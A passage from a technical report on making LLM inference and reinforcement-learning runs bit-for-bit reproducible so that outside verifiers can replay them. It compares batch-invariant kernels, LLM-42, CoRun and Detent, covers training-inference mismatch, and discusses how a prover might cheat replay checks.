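where X contains the values for every request in the batch. If they range from −1 to 1, α is about 0.008, and the method stores 0.5 as roughly 0.502. If another request contains a value of 10, α rises to about 0.043 and the same 0.5 becomes roughly 0.518. No order of addition can correct this, because the kernel now has different numbers to add.

*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) isolated the effect by keeping the batch shape fixed and changing only the other texts in the batch. With batch-wide scaling, changing those texts altered some of the labels that GPT-2 assigned to a text, and the effect was stronger in larger batches. Fixing the scale in advance restored identical bits.

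A quantized model's answers can depend on the batch even without a shared scale. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) examined LLM.int8(), a method that uses the whole batch to decide which values to keep in 16 bits. Rearranging the batch changed between 0.8 and 6.4 percent of six models' answers, compared with at most 0.6 percent without quantization. Even without the batch-wide decision, rounding to 8 bits was enough to turn small differences from the batch's shape and padding into different answers. Batch-invariant kernels could presumably prevent much of that, whereas removing the effect of a shared scale requires a different quantization method. 8-bit models can work with these kernels, and vLLM's list of tested models includes an FP8 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

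## Cheaper ways to repeatable output: checked decoding, fixed batch shapes and pinned kernel choice

Batch-invariant kernels produce the same bits for a request at every batch size. That is more than a replay needs, and the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM achieve it by using one conservative kernel per operation. Three systems from 2026 make output repeatable while keeping most of the fast kernels. LLM-42 generates text in ordinary, changing batches and then rechecks it in a batch of fixed size. CoRun keeps every decoding batch at one size. Detent lets the batches vary but stops them from affecting which kernel runs.

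LLM-42 and CoRun depend on position invariance, a weaker property than batch invariance. As Zhao and colleagues define it, reordering the rows of a batch reorders the results and changes nothing else:

F_n(PX) = P F_n(X),

where F_n is the kernel applied to n rows, X is the batch and P is any reordering. The kernel in the earlier example of summing rows on two cores has this property. It adds every row of a batch in the same order, so a request gets the same sum in any place, and its bits change only if the number of rows changes. Most standard kernels for matrix multiplication and normalization work this way. Ring all-reduce and attention that splits the text do not, so both systems restrict their use.

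A kernel must also repeat its result when the shape stays the same, and an engine's default kernels don't always do this. *BlockLock* describes an H100 that processed one request at a time and still produced two different texts in four runs of the same prompt. The cause was the default attention kernel in cuDNN, NVIDIA's neural-network library. One logit had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, a single rounding step in bfloat16. Every run matched once that kernel was disabled. Such failures seem uncommon. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) repeated identical batches with six image-generating models on three types of GPU and got the same bits in every check.

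### Decode first, check afterwards

Gond and colleagues published LLM-42 in January 2026. It borrows the structure of speculative decoding, but one model both proposes the tokens and checks them, so any mismatch comes from rounding. With a window of four tokens, it works as follows:

1. The engine prefills the prompt without mixing in other requests, so the first output token, T0, is repeatable.
2. It decodes three candidate tokens on the fast path, alongside whatever other requests are running.
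3. It feeds T0 and the three candidates through the model in one verification pass of fixed size, which gives its own choice for each of the next four positions.
4. If the first three choices match the candidates, the engine keeps all three and adds the fourth choice. If only the first matches, it keeps that candidate, takes the second token from the verification pass, discards the other two candidates and resumes decoding from there.
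5. It overwrites the key-value cache for these positions with the values from the verification pass.

Without the last step, matching tokens could still leave slightly different values in the cache, which could later change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. Every pass adds at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck. If a text ends partway through a window, the engine fills the rest with dummy tokens. LLM-42 uses SGLang's seeded sampler, so it also works above temperature 0.

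Very short verification windows use the GPU poorly, so verification takes up to 0.75 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.05 milliseconds for 512-token windows. But longer windows can waste more work, because the engine must recompute every token in the window after a mismatch. In a test with requests arriving over time, it recomputed 6.8 percent of tokens with 32-token windows and 46 percent with 256-token windows. Gond and colleagues therefore verify short windows from several requests together, such as eight windows of 32 tokens, which keeps the GPU busy and limits the work lost to mismatches.

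The tests of LLM-42 used Llama-3.1-8B on H100s. In the example where one deterministic request cut SGLang's throughput by more than half, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, close to the stock engine's 931. When all 4,096 requests needed deterministic output and were available from the start, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6 percent slower on the other. It recomputed at most 11 percent of the tokens.

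Zhao and colleagues got less favorable results with other models and 64-token windows. LLM-42 discarded 18 percent of the tokens it decoded with Qwen3-8B, 24 percent with Qwen3-32B and 45 percent with the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last figure is probably so high because the model's router is sensitive to rounding. In their test, LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels when every request had to be deterministic.

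LLM-42's main advantage is that its overhead grows with the share of requests that need determinism. But those requests must be marked before they are generated, so a verifier that checks only 1 percent of rollouts can't limit determinism to that sample without showing the prover which rollouts to keep honest. If the verifier draws the sample afterwards, as it should, every rollout has to be deterministic.

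The prototype also briefly pauses all requests during verification, including those that don't need verifying. Prefill and decode still add numbers in different orders, so the engine can't reuse cached text between requests or between the turns of one conversation. This is a serious drawback for agents and GRPO, where there are many chances to reuse it.

Most of the verification turns out to be unnecessary. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared five models' batched output with a deterministic reference and found that only 0.3 to 1.3 percent of tokens changed. Its system verifies a token only if the gap between the two highest logits is below a threshold. With Llama-3.1-8B on an A6000 GPU, it verified 19 percent of the tokens and ran 29 percent slower than the stock engine, while LLM-42 ran 65 percent slower. With a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, near-ties were so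 common that it had to verify half the tokens, and it was slower than LLM-42.

The threshold is also hard to set safely. If rounding moves each logit by at most ε, two tokens can swap ranks only when their logits are less than 2ε apart. The largest shift Chu and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.91, which suggests a threshold of about 1.8. Yet 1.7 percent of texts still changed at a threshold of 2, and none did at 4. Some later prompt might need an even higher threshold. MarginGate also leaves the cached values alone unless a token changes, so the logits may differ in some bits even when the text matches. It covers only temperature 0, so it is unsuitable for rollouts in its present form.

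### One size for every decoding batch

CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues presented in August 2026, controls the batch from the start, so it has nothing to check or roll back. Each prompt goes through prefill alone. The engine still cuts a long prompt into chunks, but other requests no longer affect where the cuts fall, and the attention kernel can safely split the text because its input is always the same. CoRun also admits a request only if memory can hold its full permitted length. Otherwise the engine might run out of memory, drop the request's cache and have to recompute it differently.

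During decoding, CoRun pads every batch to the maximum number of simultaneous requests, which was 256 in the tests. If 200 rollouts are running, the other 56 slots hold padding that the engine ignores. All decoding steps can then reuse one CUDA graph. CoRun also turns off attention splitting in this phase, adds results across GPUs in a fixed tree, and gives each request its own random number generator.

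The resulting guarantee has a formal statement:

Y(x, s; C, p, a) = Y(x, s; C′, p′, a′).

Here Y is the output for prompt x and seed s, C is the set of other requests, p is the request's place in the batch and a is the order of arrival. C, p and a can change freely, but the model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and degree of tensor parallelism must stay the same.

The proof goes token by token. Each request is prefilled alone, so two runs of the same request begin with identical logits and an identical cache. Every decoding step uses a batch of 256, so if the two runs are in the same state before a step, position invariance gives them the same logits wherever they are in the batch. The request's own random generator supplies the same noise in both runs, so they pick the same token and enter the next step in the same state.

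Zhao and colleagues tested the guarantee by running 32 prompts per model, once alone and once in a batch of 32, with seeded sampling at temperature 0.6. All tokens and logprobs matched, but each output had at most eight tokens. For rollouts of 10,000 tokens, the guarantee depends mainly on the proof and on whether every kernel is position-invariant.

The speed tests were larger, using three large mixture-of-experts models (Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Hy3) on production traffic, code editing and artificial requests of fixed length. CoRun had 15 to 324 percent higher throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. One decoding step with 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds in stock vLLM, 32.6 in CoRun and 88.4 in the batch-invariant mode.

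CoRun is slow during prefill because prompts have to queue. On one production workload, it generated nothing for the first 30 seconds while it processed the prompts, whereas stock vLLM finished the entire job in 37 seconds. CoRun's decoding speed then reached 83 percent of stock vLLM's peak. Turning off attention splitting reduced throughput by 15 to 41 percent when prompt lengths varied, but by only 1 to 9 percent when they were similar.

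Padding wastes a lot of computation when few requests are running. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the padded batch exceeded 64 places. Zhao and colleagues recommend the system for reinforcement learning, where rollouts are long and many run at once. That seems right for most of a training step, but rollouts finish at different times, and the last few would keep running in a batch of 256 that is nearly all padding. The production workload had such a tail, and CoRun's gains were smallest there.

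BlockLock reduces this waste by fixing the batch at the number of requests in the group. It pads their prompts to a common width so they can share one prefill. With four requests on an A6000, this took 2.5 to 2.7 percent longer than ordinary batching, while the BlockLock paper's own version of CoRun took more than three times as long. The test was unfavorable to CoRun because it was decoding four requests in a batch with 256 places. With prompts padded to 4,096 tokens, BlockLock was slightly slower than the CoRun version. BlockLock's guarantee holds only if the replay uses the same batch size and padded width as the original run, so a verifier would need a record of both for each group.

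### Fixing what decides the kernel

Detent, which Xin and colleagues released in November 2026, keeps a set of fast kernels and chooses among them independently of the batch. This works because many fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own. For example, an attention kernel that always splits a text every 256 tokens gives a request the same bits in any batch, and so does one that always splits it every 512. The output varies only because the engine switches between such kernels as the batch changes.

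Detent replaces the engine's kernel-selection code with a small program written in a restricted form of Python. The program takes facts about the deployment, such as the GPU type and the model's dimensions, and facts about the batch, such as its token count. It returns the kernel to run and its settings. The engine runs this same program while serving, so any analysis of the program also applies to the engine's kernel choices.

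The deployment facts are known in advance, so Detent substitutes them first and simplifies the program into a graph of which values depend on which others. A solver then looks for values to pin, or replace with constants, so that no path leads from the batch to a kernel setting. Suppose a program uses the batch's token count to look up a row in a table and reads three settings from that row. Pinning the row number alone would stop the batch from affecting all three settings, so they wouldn't need to be pinned separately. Finding the smallest set of values that blocks every path is a standard problem, the minimum cut, and efficient algorithms exist for it.

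In the attention program for Llama-3.1-70B, the graph has 8,076 values and 26 outputs. Only three outputs depend on the batch, and the solver pins them directly. In the program for Qwen3-30B-A3B's expert layers, 16 outputs depend on the batch. Pinning the table row covers 14 of them, and three pins cover all 16.

The solver can't use every constant, because some combinations of settings would violate a kernel's requirements. It rules these out by testing candidates against conditions written into the program. For attention in the Qwen model, 2,976 of 7,168 candidates passed. If a new batch breaks a condition during serving, the engine stops with an error instead of silently switching kernels. This helps a verifier, because a silent switch would later look like a mismatch.

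A tuner then picks the fastest permitted constants for the expected traffic. It assumes that different kinds of kernels don't affect each other's running time, so that the total is

T(a) = C + Σ_f T_f(a_f),

where T_f(a_f) is the time spent in kernel family f (attention, for instance) with settings a_f, and C is everything else. The tuner can then optimize each family separately and search 3,020 options instead of 1.6 million combinations. In practice the families did interact slightly, by up to about 1 percent of GPU time, which puts the tuner's choice within about 2 percent of the best one. Tuning took 10 to 20 minutes per workload. The chosen constants, together with a few deployment settings such as the interval at which attention splits a text, form the commitment tuple, which stays fixed while the engine serves.

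Xin and colleagues tested Detent with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s, in both SGLang and vLLM. It passed the bit-comparison tests that the stock engines had failed. Averaged over several loads for each type of traffic, with separate tuning for each load, its latency per output token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the stock engine. For individual loads, the median ranged from 1.01 to 1.22 times stock.

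The speed depends heavily on the tuple. In SGLang, an untuned default took up to 3.3 times as long as a tuned one. On a workload of long documents, a tuple tuned for chat took 4.2 times as long as the right one, and the median wait for the first token rose from 0.24 to 4.75 seconds. A reinforcement-learning run could have this problem too, since rollouts often get longer as training proceeds.

Only some of the fast kernels Detent needs already existed. It uses existing kernels for matrix multiplication and expert layers, but its developers had to write their own all-reduce and modify FlashAttention-3 to split texts at fixed intervals.

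### Detent against LLM-42

Xin and colleagues also moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and compared it with Detent, using Llama-3.1-8B on one H100. The table's latency columns divide LLM-42's median by Detent's, and its throughput columns divide Detent's throughput by LLM-42's, so numbers above 1 favor Detent. Detent made every request deterministic in every run.

| Share of requests LLM-42 made deterministic | Chat latency, 12 requests per second | Chat latency, 18 per second | Chat throughput | Long-document throughput |
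|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 1.27 | 1.53 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2.02 | 3.25 | 1.73 | 1.06 |
| 100% | 3.95 | 5.15 | 2.15 | 1.22 |

The bottom row applies to a training run whose rollouts must all be replayable. Throughput matters more than latency in such a run, and the throughput columns show a smaller gap.

The port's results warrant some caution. Its latency was within 1.1 percent of the official LLM-42's, but it failed a throughput check that Xin and colleagues had specified in advance. That check measured LLM-42 relative to SGLang's deterministic mode, which is much faster in the newer version. After seeing the data, they switched to comparing throughput directly, and the port came within 1.3 percent of the original. The new check is more sensible, but it would be more convincing if they had chosen it beforehand. At low shares of deterministic requests,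 the port's median latency was also about 20 percent above stock, while Gond and colleagues found it only 3 percent above with 2 percent of requests deterministic. Different versions of the H100 and of SGLang may explain the gap.

The faster deterministic mode also weakens the case for LLM-42, which usually had higher throughput in the original tests. The throughput ratios that Xin and colleagues report imply that LLM-42, with every request deterministic, reached only about 54 percent of the deterministic mode's throughput on chat and 91 percent on long documents.

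Xin and colleagues did not run CoRun, and the two systems' published results use different models and measures. On present evidence, Detent looks like the better choice for rollouts, mainly because it can still split attention over long texts and reuse cached text between turns. CoRun is much simpler to add to an engine and may be good enough when many rollouts of similar length run together.

### What a verifier has to reproduce

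With all three systems, the prover doesn't need to record which requests shared a batch. They still require the same GPU type, software and degree of tensor parallelism, and each has its own settings that the prover must also record.

| | LLM-42 | CoRun | Detent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | size of the verification pass | one prompt per prefill; size of the decoding batch | values that decide the kernel |
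| Main source of extra cost | verification and discarded tokens | waiting in prefill, padding | less freedom to adapt to each batch |
| Extra settings to record | window length, windows per pass | padded batch size, chunk size | commitment tuple |
| Likely form of exact replay | recorded tokens in fixed windows | decoding again, one token at a time | a single prefill of the recorded text |

The last row greatly affects how much work the verifier has to do. In LLM-42, every accepted token agrees with the fixed verification pass, so a verifier should be able to ignore the fast path. It can prefill the prompt alone and then run the recorded tokens through windows of the same size. For the logprobs to match as well, the prover has to save the ones from the verification pass, because those from the fast path will often differ in the last digits.

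CoRun generates tokens in a decoding batch of 256. A prefill pass over the same text has a different shape, so its bits would probably differ, and the verifier has to decode again instead. That takes roughly as much compute as the original decoding, although the verifier can fill all 256 places with rollouts it wants to check. Detent's kernels give the same bits in prefill and decode, so a verifier can rescore rollouts exactly and in parallel.

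A verifier can't work out Detent's tuple independently, because the tuner chooses settings by timing kernels and, like other autotuners, may pick different settings each time. The prover therefore has to record the tuple and, if it retunes during training, the step at which each new tuple took effect.

The prover should commit to these settings, along with the prompts and sampling settings, before anyone generates the random value behind the seeds. Otherwise the prover could try many tuples and keep one that resolves a near-tie between tokens in its favor. Many of the permitted tuples give identical bits, and the rest would change only a few tokens directly, so choosing a tuple gives the prover less control than choosing seeds would. Still, committing early adds no overhead, and the same precaution applies to LLM-42's windows and CoRun's batch size.

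Detent's guarantee also depends on the kernels that its users supply, and language models now write some of these. *God Does Not Play Dice* reports that its test for batch invariance applied to 83 published AI-written kernels, and 19 of them failed. When three kernel-writing agents had the paper's acceptance test added, the share of correct kernels that were batch-invariant rose from 68 to 92 percent, and the kernels kept 92 percent of their average speedup. A pinned kernel whose output still depends on the batch would make an honest prover fail replay, so prover and verifier should test each kernel in different batches before the run.

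## Replaying a whole reinforcement-learning run

A reinforcement-learning run passes every rollout through the model twice. The inference engine generates the text, and then the trainer runs that text through the same weights to compute their update. The two passes rarely give the same probabilities, and the difference can ruin training, so developers want the passes to agree. Software that makes them agree also helps verifiers, because it can rescore a rollout exactly.

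### One model, two sets of probabilities

The trainer is usually a separate program, such as Megatron or PyTorch's FSDP, with its own kernels, batch shapes and way of splitting the model over GPUs. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines the mismatch at each token as

δ_t = log π_train(a_t | s_t) − log π_rollout(a_t | s_t),

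where a_t is the token and s_t is the text before it. In a sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote about a competition problem, δ was close to zero at most positions. But after the words "The problem states", the inference engine continued with "that", while the trainer gave 56 percent to a colon and a line break. In a training run with Qwen3-1.7B, the largest differences in a batch came close to 1, which means that one engine gave the token 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

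On-policy algorithms assume that the model being updated generated the rollouts. If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 30 percent and the trainer gives it 20 percent, the token appears one and a half times as often as the trainer's probability implies. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that such rollouts are only nominally on-policy, because the trainer is in effect updating a slightly different model from the one that generated them.

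The usual correction is importance weighting, which multiplies the token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. This corrects the choice of that token but not the text before it, which also came from the inference engine. An unbiased correction multiplies the ratios of all the tokens, and over a long text the product varies widely. If δ has random signs and a typical size of 0.01, the differences over 10,000 tokens usually add up to about 1 in either direction, so weights of 0.37 or 2.7 would be common. Developers therefore cap large ratios or discard the texts that have them, which brings back some bias.

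### What the mismatch does to training

To isolate the effect, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, an inference engine that uses the trainer's model code and kernels, so δ is always zero. In one comparison, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on mathematics problems with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update from each batch of rollouts. With vLLM as the inference engine, the training reward rose until about step 280 and then fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.753.

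In GRPO runs with Qwen3-1.7B, the reward also fell with vLLM, while it stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. How it fell depended on where GRPO got the old probabilities that it compares with the new ones. When the trainer recomputed them, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, recovered somewhat, and dropped to nearly zero by step 1,665. When the trainer used vLLM's logprobs, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. A verifier who recomputes an update has to know which method the trainer used, because the two give different gradients from the same rollouts.

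Xin and colleagues saw a similar collapse on a test from *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The test uses 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time, so a sound algorithm should eventually train the model to solve nearly all of them. With stock software, the reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29.2 to 8.5 percent. With Detent's kernels in both the inference engine and the trainer, the reward reached 0.843 by step 600.

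Training can also stay stable without exact agreement. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on Bigmath, a set of mathematics problems, with rollouts of up to 4,096 tokens. It tracked the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the trainer's and inference engine's probabilities are. Without correction, the KL and the loss spiked around step 318 and the reward collapsed. Training went smoothly both with importance weighting, where the KL stayed near 0.001, and with bit-identical engines, where it was zero throughout.

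Jiang's *IsoExec*, an August 2026 article from the developers of the training program SkyRL, reports no meaningful gain in reward from removing the mismatch in a 50-step run, but most of the collapses above took hundreds of steps. Jiang also cites an experiment by the company Fireworks with the much larger model GLM-5.2, in which the reward collapsed around step 20 in one run, while a bitwise-aligned run remained stable. How soon the mismatch does damage, if it does any, probably depends on the model and the algorithm.

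### Narrowing the gap

Qi and colleagues attribute most of the problem to bfloat16. Switching both engines to FP16 made the mismatch over whole texts about 24 times smaller when the trainer rescored answers to competition problems. In their 1,460-problem test, ordinary GRPO in bfloat16 peaked at 73 or 84 percent accuracy, depending on the training program, and then collapsed. In FP16, training reached about 99 percent. Keeping the trainer in bfloat16 but running inference in FP32 also stabilized training, though generation took nearly three times as long.

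FP16 gets its extra precision by giving up range. Its largest number is about 65,000. Very small gradients round to zero, so the trainer multiplies the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same factor afterwards. Qi and colleagues expect overflow to need more care in extremely large models. FP16 would let a verifier use a tighter tolerance when rescoring, but the engines' outputs would still differ in their bits because the engines use different kernels.

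For mixture-of-experts models, LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a further remedy, in which the training program records which experts the inference engine chose for each token and makes the trainer use the same ones. This removes the largest jumps, and *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) counts it among the methods that stabilize training. It also adds the expert choices to the record a verifier needs, because recomputing the update without them could send some tokens to different experts and produce a different gradient.

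### Making the trainer match the inference engine

The trainer and the inference engine agree exactly only if they do the same arithmetic, and making each one deterministic doesn't ensure that. Xin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K for 100 steps and measured the share of tokens whose logprobs were bit-identical in the two engines. With stock software, the share ranged from 1.0 to 47.7 percent over the run. SGLang's deterministic mode, paired with a trainer that used batch-invariant operations, raised the range only to 9.9 to 63.9 percent. When the trainer ran Detent's own serving kernels with the same committed settings, every token matched at every step.

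Developers have reached this result in several ways. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a joint project with TorchTitan, a PyTorch training program. The developers compared every kernel call in the forward pass, imported vLLM's operations into the trainer, and wrote new backward passes for them. Two copies of the model code remained, so a small edit to either could break the match. Zhang and colleagues dealt with the difference in GPU counts by using tree-based kernels, which gave zero divergence between vLLM and an FSDP trainer that didn't split its layers.

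IsoExec uses one model definition for both engines, plus a file called an execution contract. For each part of the model, the contract lists the kernel and the constants that affect rounding, separately for training, prefill and decode. Each engine computes a hash of the contract, and the software checks that the hashes match. It also rejects a GPU count unless someone has shown that the bits stay the same with that many GPUs. An outside verifier could run the same check before starting a replay, to avoid wasting GPU time on a setup that can't match.

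| Source | Model and task | Length | Reported cost against the ordinary setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with TorchTitan | Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 100 steps | 2.4 times as slow |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 100 steps | at most 1.04 times the time per token |
| Xin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the 1,460-problem test | 600 steps | 1.18 times the time per token |
| Jiang | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, DAPO-Math-17k | 50 steps | 1.25 times the time per step |

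The vLLM figure comes from a first version that ran everything on one machine, alternated between generation and training, and did not compile the model code. The later figures suggest that exact agreement is now practical, at least for models that fit on one machine. In Jiang's test on eight H100s, an average step took 1,534 seconds instead of 1,225, and most of the extra time went into generation.

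Jiang's claim is also slightly weaker than the others. Jiang reports zero mismatch only for the computations that the contract covers, and a reduced average logprob difference for the whole pipeline. A verifier who wants exact bits would have to find the source of the remaining difference.

Newer model designs can make agreement harder. Qwen3.5 replaces some attention layers with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text. Trainers normally compute this summary in chunks, while decoding updates it after every token. The two methods' outputs for a layer differed by as much as 0.25. TorchTitan's developers used the token-by-token method in both engines, which slowed mathematics training by a factor of two to three and an agent task by a factor of about five. IsoExec's method keeps most of the computation parallel, and a layer's training pass takes 1.43 times as long as usual.

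As of August 2026, exact alignment in Miles worked only for the Qwen 3 family. LMSYS also demonstrated Miles on 64 GPUs with GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, but without exact alignment. That run split each layer over two GPUs for training and eight for rollouts.

### Running the same training twice

Even if the trainer's logprobs all match the inference engine's during the original run, a verifier may not be able to repeat the run later. The trainer could add up the gradient in a different order next time, which would change the weights and all later rollouts. A run can also be repeatable when the two engines' logprobs differ, as long as each engine reproduces its own rounding errors.

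In September 2025, LMSYS got identical training curves from two separate GRPO runs with Qwen3-8B, using slime, an open-source program that connects SGLang to Megatron. The curves matched even though LMSYS still listed agreement between trainer and inference engine as future work. The *Reproducibility* page of slime's documentation provides a smaller example that trains Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. The example turns on the deterministic modes of SGLang and Megatron, selects FlashInfer for attention, and makes NCCL always use its ring algorithm. It also bans nondeterministic kernels in NVIDIA's training library and gives cuBLAS a fixed working memory.

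For the Qwen3-8B runs, LMSYS also had to replace FlashAttention-3 in the trainer with the older FlashAttention-2, which has a deterministic backward pass, and set PyTorch to stop with an error if an operation had no deterministic version.

verl, another widely used training program, has a similar mode. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, last updated in June, promise that two identical runs will have reward curves that match in every bit. The mode combines vLLM's batch-invariant kernels with deterministic PyTorch operations. It also gives every request a fixed priority and a predictable route to one of the inference servers, because a request's seed is a base seed plus the number of the server that handles it. A replay therefore needs the same number of servers.

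Read literally, this rule gives every request on one server the same seed. Developers should check that this doesn't produce identical answers within a GRPO group, as they should with SGLang's default seed.

Hu and colleagues recommend the mode only for debugging, regression tests and research, not for production. They estimate that it lowers throughput by 10 to 30 percent. The loss can be much larger if a second model assigns the rewards, because verl must then score the answers one at a time. Where PyTorch has no deterministic version of an operation, verl prints a warning and continues, so a run can finish without being repeatable. A prover who has promised exact replay would be better off with LMSYS's stricter setting. verl supports the mode only with vLLM, not with SGLang or TensorRT-LLM.

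Matching reward curves are fairly weak evidence of an exact repeat. A reward is usually 0 or 1, so slightly different weights can give the same rewards for a while. The full test in verl's documentation trains a model with half a billion parameters for five steps on two GPUs, which leaves little time for a small difference to change the rewards. Comparing a hash of the weights after every step would be stronger evidence and take little extra work.

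These repeats also used the same software and presumably the same kind of hardware, which *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) gives as a condition for a valid replay. An outsider would need a copy of the prover's setup, and none of these demonstrations tested whether an outsider could build one from the record alone.

Rollouts alone have been replayed exactly on larger models. Xin and colleagues generated 512 seeded answers to GSM8K problems at temperature 1 with each of three models. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on one H100, and Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-3.1-70B on four each. They regenerated the answers alongside other requests and with different parts of the prompt cached. For each model, all 512 answers matched bit for bit, as did their logprobs when rescored. Detent's throughput was 84 to 92 percent of the stock engine's.

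Even with no failures in 512 rollouts, the failure rate could still be up to about 0.6 percent, or as many as 23 failures in a step with 4,000 rollouts. Longer texts would also give an undetected flaw more chances to appear. Detent's design is a stronger reason to expect exact replay than this test result.

### The backward pass

A KL divergence of zero concerns only the forward pass, so the atomic additions in some backward kernels can still change the weight update. Thinking Machines Lab names FlashAttention's backward pass as the only common language-model operation where avoiding atomics adds substantial overhead. The standard version in Triton, a language for GPU kernels, avoids them by repeating part of the calculation, which takes 40 percent more arithmetic. Another solution gives each core its own buffer and adds up the buffers in a fixed order, which takes extra memory. A developer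 who cares only about stable training can keep the atomics, since the order of addition in the gradient doesn't affect whether the trainer and the inference engine agree on a token's probability.

A batch-invariant kernel can keep other requests from changing a rollout's result in the forward pass, but it doesn't make the gradient reproducible, because the gradient is a sum over all the rollouts in the step. To get the same bits, the verifier has to process the rollouts in the same groups and order, and combine the subtotals from the same number of GPUs, unless the trainer uses an addition scheme whose result doesn't depend on the GPU count.

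LMSYS reports that a training step usually changes only about 2 percent of the parameters in the bfloat16 copy that the inference engine uses, because most updates are too small to reach the next representable number. Trainers normally also keep a more precise copy, so a tiny difference in the gradient could leave the bfloat16 weights unchanged at first and appear in them only many steps later. A verifier should compare the precise copy and the optimizer's state as well as the weights that the trainer sends out.

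### Agents, tools and the outside world

verl's full determinism covers only rollouts in which the model answers once. Hu and colleagues give two reasons for excluding agents that call tools. The code for such rollouts assigns random request numbers and sets no priority, so the fixed routing doesn't apply. Tool calls also take a different amount of time on each run, so requests reach vLLM in an unpredictable order, which the documentation calls inherent to agents.

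The second reason seems overstated. If the kernels are batch-invariant and each request carries its own seed, the order of arrival shouldn't change any tokens. verl's difficulty probably comes partly from tying the seed to the server. Xin and colleagues haven't yet trained agents with Detent and name this as their next goal, so none of these sources shows that a whole agent run repeats exactly.

Timing can also change a run outside the inference engine. A command that finishes in 29 seconds during the original run may take 31 seconds in the replay and exceed a 30-second limit, so the agent reads an error message instead of a result. In Miles, the trainer also takes groups of rollouts as they finish, without waiting for the slowest ones, so which rollouts enter each update depends on how long the tools took. No seed can reproduce that timing, so the prover has to record which rollouts went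 into each update and which version of the weights generated each rollout.

Converting between text and tokens causes another mismatch. An agent program reads the model's output as text, extracts the tool call, and builds the input for the next turn. When it converts the text back into tokens, they can differ from the ones the model wrote. For example, the model may have written a word as two tokens where the tokenizer uses one. The trainer would then compute probabilities for tokens the model never chose, even with perfect kernels. Miles avoids this by keeping the original tokens and converting only the new messages at each turn.

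A verifier can often rerun tools such as compilers and test suites, particularly if each task starts in a fresh sandbox built from a saved image, as in Miles. But a web page may have changed or disappeared, and a clock will show a different time. The prover has to save results like these, and the replay feeds them to the model in place of a live call.

Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI*, describes this method for chains of model and tool calls. Alimoğlu notes that the replay checks whether the rest of the chain is consistent with the recorded value, but can't establish that the outside event happened. For example, one step in the test system fetches a random integer from a website. When the replay uses the recorded integer instead of making a live request, almost nothing in that step is left to check.

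A prover could exploit this in a training run. Suppose an agent searches the web for an answer, and the prover replaces the page it received with an invented one that leads to a high reward. If the prover swaps the page before the model continues, the model generates the rest of the rollout in response to the false page, so the seed, tokens, logprobs and weight update all match in the replay. To catch the substitution, the verifier would need evidence from outside the record, such as an independent archive of the page or a signature from the site that served it.

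## Recording the conditions of a run so that its exact bits can be recomputed

Batch-invariant kernels, fixed batch sizes and pinned kernel choices all require the developer to change the inference engine. The developer can instead keep the ordinary fast kernels and record all the conditions that determine how they round. A verifier can then recreate those conditions on the same kind of GPU or calculate the rounding in software. Recording them adds almost no work during the run, but it makes the replay harder because some of the conditions can change with every token.

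### What the record has to contain

Cankaya, who found that stock engines repeat their bits under fixed conditions, lists five things that a verifier needs to know.

| Item | Why it affects the bits | How often it changes in a training run |
|---|---|---|
| GPU model | chips add products and approximate functions differently | rarely |
| Exact weights, in the number format used for inference | they are inputs, and the format affects which kernel runs | at every update |
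| Parallel layout, separately for prefill and decode | it sets how many subtotals each sum has | rarely |
| Software versions and any custom kernels | they determine which kernel the library picks | rarely |
| Batch size at each forward pass | it sets the shapes of the matrices | up to once per token |

If one forward pass mixes prefill and decode, the record must also include the phase and length of every request in the pass, because together they determine the shapes. The list covers only what is needed to recompute the logits, so the record must also include the seed and sampling settings.

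These items are enough because additions happen at two levels, and both follow fixed rules. Inside a tensor core, the circuit determines how products are combined. Above it, the software chooses a kernel based on the matrix shapes, the number format and the library version, and the kernel adds in a set order. The items are not enough for kernels with atomic additions, whose order depends on timing that no practical log could capture.

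A prover should test its own setup before promising exact replay. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs of inference, compared 20 repeated GPU inferences with earlier runs on the same input, and four produced different tokens. The paper attributes this to the order of floating-point operations but doesn't identify the kernel responsible. *EigenAI* also reports mismatches caused by faulty memory, which its developers dealt with by turning on error correction.

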